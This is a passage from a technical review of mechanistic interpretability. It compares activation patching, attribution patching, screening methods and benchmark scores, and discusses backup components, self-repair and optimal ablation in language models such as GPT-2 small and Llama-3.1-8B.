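A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of important neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". Researchers can patch features like any other component, but one layer's dictionary may contain tens of thousands of them, so they usually estimate the features' effects with gradients.

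*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues, did this with integrated gradients. It also treated the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce as a separate component, the error node, so that the features and the error together equal the original vector. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M with the same autoencoders. Relevance patching found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from ten-step integrated gradients, without the extra passes. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the interpretable features alone are not enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

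Attribution patching works well for individual features. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small's residual stream, and the correlation between first-order estimates and true effects was at least 0.9996. The method is least accurate when patching the whole stream, but a single feature changes only a small part of it. Adding the second-order term reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the correlation was already so high that this can hardly have changed the features' ranking.

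Exact patching also takes fewer model runs than there are features, because most features are zero at any given token, and patching a feature that is zero on both prompts changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons. For small models and short prompts, it may therefore be practical to patch every active feature exactly.

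## How many model runs each method needs, and what screening loses

The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of components for single patches and with the square of that number for pairs. Attribution patching takes three passes for any number of components. The table compares GPT-2 small with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads and the largest model in several patching studies from 2026. For the exact methods, the table counts only patched runs, but each prompt pair also needs a clean run and a corrupted run.

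| Experiment | GPT-2 small, 1 prompt pair | GPT-2 small, 100 pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 pair | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 14,400 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 950,400 | 507,904 | 50.8 million |
| Pairs of residual stream nodes, 10 tokens | 7,140 | 714,000 | 51,040 | 5.1 million |
| Path patching of every edge | 32,491 | 3.2 million | 1,592,881 | 159 million |
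| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 200 forward, 100 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward | 200 forward, 100 backward |

GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, and taking one head from each layer gives 144 head pairs per layer pair, or 9,504 in total. Another 792 head pairs are within a single layer, so neither head can act through the other.

The edge counts treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate receivers. Llama's heads share keys and values in groups of four, so counting each shared input once would roughly halve its total. The strict form of path patching takes one run per edge. The version that Wang and colleagues used takes two, but the run that freezes the other heads can record the inputs of all later heads at once, so it is needed only once per sender. They also skipped most edges in their IOI search, because they looked only for senders to receivers they had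 already found. Five rounds, each with at most 144 senders and two runs per sender, take at most 1,440 runs.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exact sweep over Llama's 1,024 heads took 97 minutes on the slowest of five tasks. At the same speed, testing all pairs of heads in different layers would take about 33 days, and testing all edges would take about 105 days.

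### Memory, batching and restarts

Stored activations take little space if researchers save each head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream. In Llama, that output is 128 numbers per token, while the projected vector is 4,096. Storing the short vectors for all heads takes about 0.26 MB per token at two bytes per number, or 2.6 GB for 100 prompts of 100 tokens. Storing the projected vectors takes 32 times as much, about 84 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model's weights. The memory needed for attention weights grows with the square of the prompt length and reaches about 2 GB for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens. An exact sweep can handle one prompt at a time and discard its activations afterwards. Attribution patching needs more memory at once because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the whole forward pass.

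Patched runs don't depend on one another, so a researcher can put 144 copies of a prompt in one batch and patch a different head in each. If the prompt is short, a GPU finishes the batch much faster than 144 separate runs, even though the amount of arithmetic is the same.

Restarting each run at the patched layer saves compute, because everything before the patch is identical to the unpatched run. In GPT-2 small, the model then recomputes 6.5 of 12 layers on average, so a sweep over all 144 heads takes as much compute as 78 full runs. For pairs, the researcher can patch the earlier head once, save the residual stream at every layer, and restart from there for each later head. The 9,504 runs then take as much compute as about 3,500 full runs. A patch also can't affect earlier tokens, so if it applies only to the last token, the model can reuse the stored keys and values of all the others.

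These savings cut the compute for a pair sweep by a factor of about three, but sweeping pairs instead of single heads takes 66 times as many runs.

### Screening by single effects

The usual shortcut is to rank candidates with a measure that takes little compute and patch only the top-ranked ones exactly. Patching each of GPT-2 small's heads alone and then testing every pair among the top 20 takes 144 + 190 = 334 runs, compared with 10,440 for all single heads and all pairs. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ranked pairs of nodes by how closely their single effects were correlated, which took 120 single patches per prompt. They then tested 200 pairs, half of them controls, instead of all 7,140.

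A screen that ranks single heads never tests a pair if either head scores low alone. In the IOI results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6 had the strongest negative cross-interaction among the pairs in the earlier table. By denoising, 5.5 ranks 19th and 8.6 ranks 133rd, so a top-20 screen would drop the pair. A noising screen would keep both heads but lose name mover 9.6, which ranks 142nd by noising. Combining the top 20 heads from denoising with the top 20 from noising keeps all three. This requires another 144 single-head runs and raises the number of pairs to test from 190 to up to 780, since the combined list can have up to 40 heads.

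But some components score zero in both directions. Suppose the output is ($A$ OR $B$) AND $C$, and every component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Patched | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 1 | 1 |

The output needs $C$ and at least one of $A$ and $B$. Restoring $A$ alone fails because $C$ is still corrupted, and corrupting $A$ alone does nothing because $B$ still works. A noising screen therefore keeps only $C$, and a denoising screen keeps none of the three. A gradient screen has the same problem and adds estimation errors, such as the one that put head 4.11 in 27th place instead of 7th.

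One way around this is to screen sets of components instead of single ones. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, a method that gives each head a trainable number controlling its chance of being selected. At each step, the method draws several sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and adjusts the numbers to favour sets with large joint effects. On Llama, the sets start at 142 heads and shrink in stages to 7. Large sets can reveal effects that no single head has, and smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same set. A statistical model fitted to the training runs predicted that shrinking sets would give better circuits than single heads on all three models tested.

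The compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of heads. For Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the task where the exact sweep took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. These times exclude the 572 training runs that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues used to choose their settings.

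### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The number of runs a method needs doesn't measure how good its circuits are. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The track includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the task right, which leaves twelve combinations of model and task.

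A method scores every component or edge, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the highest scores. It then patches everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt and computes the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. The benchmark measures $f$ for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the graph and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is a perfect score.

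Exact edge patching was practical only for the two smallest models, since the benchmark left out methods that took more than a week. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give these CPR scores on the hidden test set:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
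| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

EAP-IG beat plain EAP on CPR for every model and task, and on Qwen it also beat the exact patching it was designed to approximate. This may be because exact patching measures each edge with the rest of the model intact, while the benchmark patches thousands of edges at once. EAP-IG averages over partly corrupted inputs, which is closer to the test conditions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, uses EAP-IG by default.

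EAP-IG's advantage over EAP nearly disappears on CMD. In Arad and colleagues' results, EAP-IG did better in four columns, worse in three, and tied in four. The choice of replacement values mattered more. EAP's CMD was worse in every column when it used average activations instead of values from the corrupted prompt. However, the test itself also patches in corrupted values, which favours methods that do the same.

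### Combining methods

The last three rows of the table come from the shared task, a 2025 competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Unlike an ordinary screen, this doesn't rule out any edge at the start, so training can still recover one that EAP-IG ranked low. For GPT-2 small, training took 1,000 steps with 20 prompts each, roughly as much compute as exact edge patching on two prompt pairs, not counting the search for good training settings.

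Averaging all four sets of scores gave the best CPR on each of the three combinations. Its CMD was no better than EAP-IG's on IOI (0.03 for GPT-2 small and 0.02 for Qwen), but on multiple choice it was 0.04, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG.

Another team kept the scores but changed how they chose edges, for example by dropping edges whose score changed sign between samples of prompts. Arad and colleagues suggest that this makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. The method had the best or joint best CMD in several columns, but on Llama's multiple-choice task its CMD was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

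### A leaderboard score of 5.6

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method, MAttr, learns one score per component or edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations outside the top-scoring set with corrupted ones, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. Because the size varies, a single training run produces a ranking for circuits of every size. After one step, the scores are, on average, a form of integrated gradients, and further training moves them away from that estimate.

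A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. They can do so by leaving out components that push the output away from that answer, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Such circuits show which components favour the answer, but they don't reproduce the full model's behaviour.

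A set of circuits with a CPR well above 1 can't also have a CMD near 0. EAP-IG scored a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. If $f$ averages 1.85, its average distance from 1 is at least 0.85, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Presumably the circuits scored for CPR keep only edges that help performance, while those scored for CMD keep edges with large effects of either sign.

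*Slaying the Hydra* computed both summaries for MAttr's released circuits on the benchmark's public test set. MAttr's total for 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 1.0 out of a possible 12, so its average CMD was about 0.92. JuntaLearner's total was 9.1 in a single untuned run. Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in the shared task, though that test selected edges and this one selected whole components. The comparison puts MAttr at a disadvantage because it was trained to raise the logit difference, not to match the full model's.

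The area under the curve also gives too much weight to large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the graph, and less than 1% comes from circuits with up to a hundredth of it. Arora and colleagues note that a random ordering gains about 0.25 from the upper half of circuit sizes alone. They propose a second measure, on a logarithmic scale, that checks only whether the circuit still favors the right answer. On that measure, MAttr was first or close behind integrated gradients, depending on which components they ranked.

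### Necessity and damage to other tasks

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is corrupted, but not whether the intact model depends on it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore add a measure called kill, the loss from patching the circuit itself divided by the loss from patching every head. A second measure, net, is kill minus the average damage the same patch does to other tasks. The table gives means over three models and five tasks, on a logarithmic scale that gives small circuits more weight.

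| How heads were ranked | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact noising, ignoring sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Here EAP beat EAP-IG, the reverse of their order on CPR. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG's top heads were often the same from task to task, so patching them damaged other tasks too. Exact single-head noising almost matched JuntaLearner, which suggests that screening by single effects loses less on these tasks than one might expect from the logic gates. JuntaLearner's advantage was clearer on Llama, where it beat every other method on all three measures.

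The loss from patching every head is also an awkward reference point, because patching only the heads in a circuit can cause a larger loss. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' IOI experiment, patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

The benchmark has one test with a known answer, a semi-synthetic model whose circuit the designers specified in advance. On this test, EAP-IG, the strongest of the original gradient methods on CPR, scored 0.71. EAP scored 0.73, a version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations instead of inputs scored 0.81, and random selection scored 0.44. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind test whether a method locates the circuit but not whether it explains what the components do, which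 still largely requires human analysis.

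## Backup components and other effects that single patches miss

Ranking components by their single effects assumes that patching an important component alone will change the output. This assumption fails when a behaviour has more causes than it needs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the philosophical theory behind patching, which counts something as a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it.

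### Two rocks and one bottle

In overdetermination, two causes act at once and either would have been enough. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock, both rocks hit a bottle at the same time, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered with only one of the rocks, so by this theory neither rock broke it. In preemption, one cause acts first. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, but Billy's would have hit it if Suzy had missed.

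Both situations are easy to build as small circuits. Let $s$ be a signal that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, let $A$ copy $s$, and let the output be $A$ OR $B$. For overdetermination, $B$ also copies $s$. For preemption, $B$ is a backup that turns on only when the signal is present and $A$ is off, so $B$ = $s$ AND NOT $A$. Both circuits output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

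| Circuit | Noise $A$ | Noise $B$ | Noise both | Denoise $A$ | Denoise $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noising one component doesn't change either circuit's output. Denoising finds both causes in the overdetermined circuit but misses the backup in the other circuit. The backup is idle in the clean run, so its clean value is 0 and copying that value into the corrupted run does nothing.

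If the backup is perfect, like the one in the table, ablating $A$ alone doesn't change the output, so simple ablation misses both $A$ and the backup. Mueller writes that with preemption, simple ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup, which is true if the backup is imperfect.

### Effects that stop partway along a chain

Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The boulder both endangers the hiker and causes the ducking, and these two effects on the hiker's survival cancel.

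An effect must pass from $A$ through $B$ to $C$ if every path from $A$ to $C$ runs through $B$ and $A can push $B$ to any of its values. Single components in a transformer rarely meet these conditions, because the residual stream carries information around every head and MLP layer. Patching $u$ may therefore leave the output unchanged even if $u$ is strongly connected to $v$ and $v$ is strongly connected to the output.

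Methods that keep only components with a measurable effect on the output can lose the early steps of a computation this way. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing in their circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. This search found features in the first layer that detect particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. It also found features for a citation format that was common in the data, which illustrates how a search for everything that influences an intermediate feature brings in much that has little to do with the behaviour.

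### How Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the best-known case of preemption in a language model while looking for components they had missed. They had identified three name movers in GPT-2 small and knocked out all three at once to check for others. They expected the model to fail at the IOI task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path patching experiment on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing the answer.

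From these they picked the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another class, using a 2% cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

Path patching found the original three name movers because it freezes all the other heads when it measures a head's direct effect on the logits, so the backups can't respond. Ordinary noising lets them respond, which helps explain why name mover 9.6 ranks near the bottom of all 144 heads under that method.

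A circuit can match the model's output and still be missing parts, such as backups. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But removing the name movers from both the small circuit and the model ruined only the circuit's performance. So they also tested the 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the model.

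### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

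Their experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They first measured how much each layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers' direct effects again. When they replaced attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. When they replaced a layer in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

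McGrath and colleagues give a toy version of each response. Let $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and $f$ is the output of a later component. If $f = -x$, the later component erases whatever $x$ writes, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact but becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, the later component is a backup, and $y$ is always $u$. Patching $x$ has no effect on $y$ in either case, even though $x$ normally supplies all of $y$ in the second.

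Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If replacing a head's output removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

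Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or MLPs. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. If they grow by 2% and the right token's logit is 15, rescaling alone returns 0.3, as much as the whole repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rescaling should affect the logit difference much less, because a 2% increase in a difference of 3.5 is only 0.07.

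Much of the remaining repair in the last MLP layer came from a few neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit but lower it less when the head is removed. These neurons varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers correct the errors that remain in the answer held in the residual stream. If an early head has already moved the name, a later head has nothing left to correct. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names, which supports this idea. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, so the idea fits some tasks better than others.

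### Backups or counterweights

*The Hydra Effect* describes two kinds of response to a patch. In one, a head takes over the work of the patched component, which makes that head a hidden cause of the behaviour. In the other, a neuron that was already active stops opposing the answer only because the patch has removed what it was opposing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly of the second kind. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, measuring the contribution of 81 later units at each step. The contributions of 68 units followed a nearly straight line, whereas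 a backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two others with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 68 units, 52 worked against the signal and 16 reinforced it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, which fits with their metric being a difference between logits.

The straight lines are good evidence against one sharp switch, but each point is an average over prompts, so many switches that flip at different steps on different prompts could also produce something close to a line. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 units because the units' weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all as counterweights, and the other three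 remain unexplained.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in unpatched models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's. The reversal grew when they scaled up the earlier layer's output. When they removed that output, some layers wrote in its direction instead, as if replacing it. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backups in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

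### The effect of a group

Whatever the mechanism, the effect of removing several components can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact formula for the difference under noising. If $E_C$ is the drop in the metric from patching every component in a group $C$, then

$$E_C = \sum_{M \in C} E_M + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

The group's effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components. For a pair, xINT is the cross-interaction from the section on paired patching. For three components it is what remains after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

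$$\text{xINT}(A,B,C) = E_{ABC} - E_{AB} - E_{AC} - E_{BC} + E_A + E_B + E_C$$

If any one of three components is enough to produce the output, patching one or two of them has an effect of 0, while patching all three has an effect of 1. The whole effect is a three-way interaction, so even testing every pair would not detect it.

A group of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ such interactions, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. The single effects of those heads sum to 5.66 logits, and patching them together has an effect of 4.75, so the interactions sum to −0.91. That total is small only because large terms cancel. The 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with an earlier circuit head contribute −3.49, and the eight pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover contribute +2.62.

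Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, less than patching the circuit's 26 heads alone. The 144-head patch also has the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The other 118 heads explain this. When the circuit is intact, patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already gone, patching them raises it by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the interaction between the circuit and the other heads.

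This is a serious problem for any method that scores heads one by one and treats the highest-scoring heads as the best set. As a group, the 118 heads help or harm depending on which other heads are working, so they have no single value to rank.

### Which backup heads gain influence

If the eight backup name movers stand in for the name movers, each should matter more once the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this by noising. The last column below adds each backup head's interaction with the three name movers to its effect in the intact model.

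| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect alone | Interaction with name movers | Effect once name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | −0.36 | +0.60 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| 9.7 | Lowers "John" | +0.34 | +0.03 | +0.36 |
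| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.10 |

Head 10.2 behaves as a backup should, as its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 switches from harming the answer to helping it. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) hardly change. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the logits, while these figures also include indirect effects. A head could therefore write the answer more strongly after the knockout and still show no gain here if later heads offset it.

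The interaction column also shows how much each head softens the loss of the name movers. By that measure, the largest contribution comes from a head outside the table, negative name mover 10.7. It goes from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 after the knockout, a change of about 1.5 logits, which is more than all eight backups' interactions combined. Most of this change comes from the head no longer opposing the right name. So at least in this circuit, much of what looks like backup is lost opposition, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. Lost opposition doesn't explain the rise from zero to +0.27.

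### Finding the missing components

Researchers found the backups by knocking out a group of heads with a known function and searching again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a procedure. The researcher supplies a set of heads, and the method ranks every other head by how much its effect grows once that set is removed. This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs for the 141 heads other than the name movers. Testing every combination would take many more runs, and the growth in a head's effect already includes its interactions of every order with the removed set.

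The ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The paper proves that no score based on measuring components one at a time in the intact model can reliably distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component. Freezing the identified heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the knockout, sharply reduced the logit difference, which confirms that part of the repair runs through them.

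But the method works only if the researcher already knows a first cause to remove, so it suits preemption better than overdetermination. When groups of three other heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The test also uses Wang and colleagues' list as the right answer, though several heads on it hardly gain influence over the logit difference.

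Patching in both directions needs no such knowledge and only doubles the number of runs. Mueller recommends it, following Heimersheim and Nanda. It helps a good deal in the IOI circuit, where noising ranks four of the eight backups among the top 26 heads and denoising ranks seven. The name movers are corrupted in a denoising run, so they don't already supply the answer. Head 11.2 ranks near the bottom in both directions, even though it changes more than any other backup after the knockout.

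Mueller also suggests forcing a normally inactive component to a high activation. In the preemption circuit, setting $B$ to 1 would reveal it immediately. In a real model, however, a head's output is a vector, so the researcher would have to know which vector to insert. The natural source is a run with the first cause knocked out, which again requires knowing that cause.

The remaining option is to search over sets. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every set soon becomes impractical as the sets grow. A greedy search, which adds the most useful head at each step, takes far fewer runs, and Mueller considers it a reasonable compromise. But when two causes are each sufficient, removing either one first changes nothing, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing either. Methods that start with large random sets, like JuntaLearner in the last section,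 can avoid this problem. The sets may still be hard to understand. When Wang and colleagues searched greedily for gaps in their circuit, the sets that exposed the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes in ways they couldn't interpret.

How much this matters depends on how common overdetermination is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that similar components usually add to one another's effects, so each one's effect can still be detected. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) has since searched for small sets of components that can produce a prediction by themselves. The model had more than one such set for half of the predictions where the paper's repair procedure succeeded. On a 24-layer model, a minority of the searches used up a budget ten times larger and returned only a bound.

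However, a second sufficient set may be an idle backup rather than a second active cause. An idle backup would pass the same test because the test switches off the components that normally keep it idle. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that different runs can return different circuits because the search is unstable or because several small subgraphs do equivalent work. Measuring each set's direct effect in the intact model, with everything else frozen, would help distinguish active causes from idle backups, since only active causes should have a direct effect.

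## Unnatural activations and results that change with the setup

Every patched run mixes values from two runs. Each head's output in the patched layer comes from a real prompt, but the residual stream then sums values from two prompts. If no prompt would produce that sum, later components may respond to it in ways that have little to do with how the model normally does the task.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that unnatural activations are hard to avoid when a patch replaces only some of the numbers in an activation. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.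 Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the combined point. Natural activations fill such a box only if each neuron can take any of its values whatever the others' values are.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

The replacement value affects how much damage a patch does. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all prompts and 3 on the other half, and the model's output is the square of that number, so 1 or 9. The table shows the results of four ways of removing the component's information.

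| Replacement | Component's value | Model's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Resampled from a random prompt | 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Optimal | 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the single constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

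$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A = a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x; A = a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the normal output $M(x)$. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the constants it might take, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

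They distinguish two ways a replacement causes damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by contradicting what the rest of the model has computed. In the example, 16 is the unavoidable error from deletion, and any error above that comes from spoofing. Spoofing doubles the error under resampling, even though resampling is the only one of the four methods that uses values the component really produces.

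For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the one from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing. Matched prompts also avoid much of the spoofing, but someone has to construct a suitable partner for every prompt.

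The method also changed the results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing, replacing the subject's embeddings with trained constants instead of noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise, so noise had apparently spread small effects over layers that do little.

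Optimal ablation doesn't keep the model in natural states, however. For example, the component in the table never outputs 2.24. The method measures the least damage that losing a component's information must cause, so it suits questions about importance better than questions about how the model responds to values it actually encounters. When researchers use it to test a circuit, they fit a constant for every component they ablate, and these constants can improve the circuit's performance by pushing the model towards the task in general.

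### How far patched activations stray

Grant and colleagues measured the problem for three methods that change part of an activation. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions that produce the intended output when patched.

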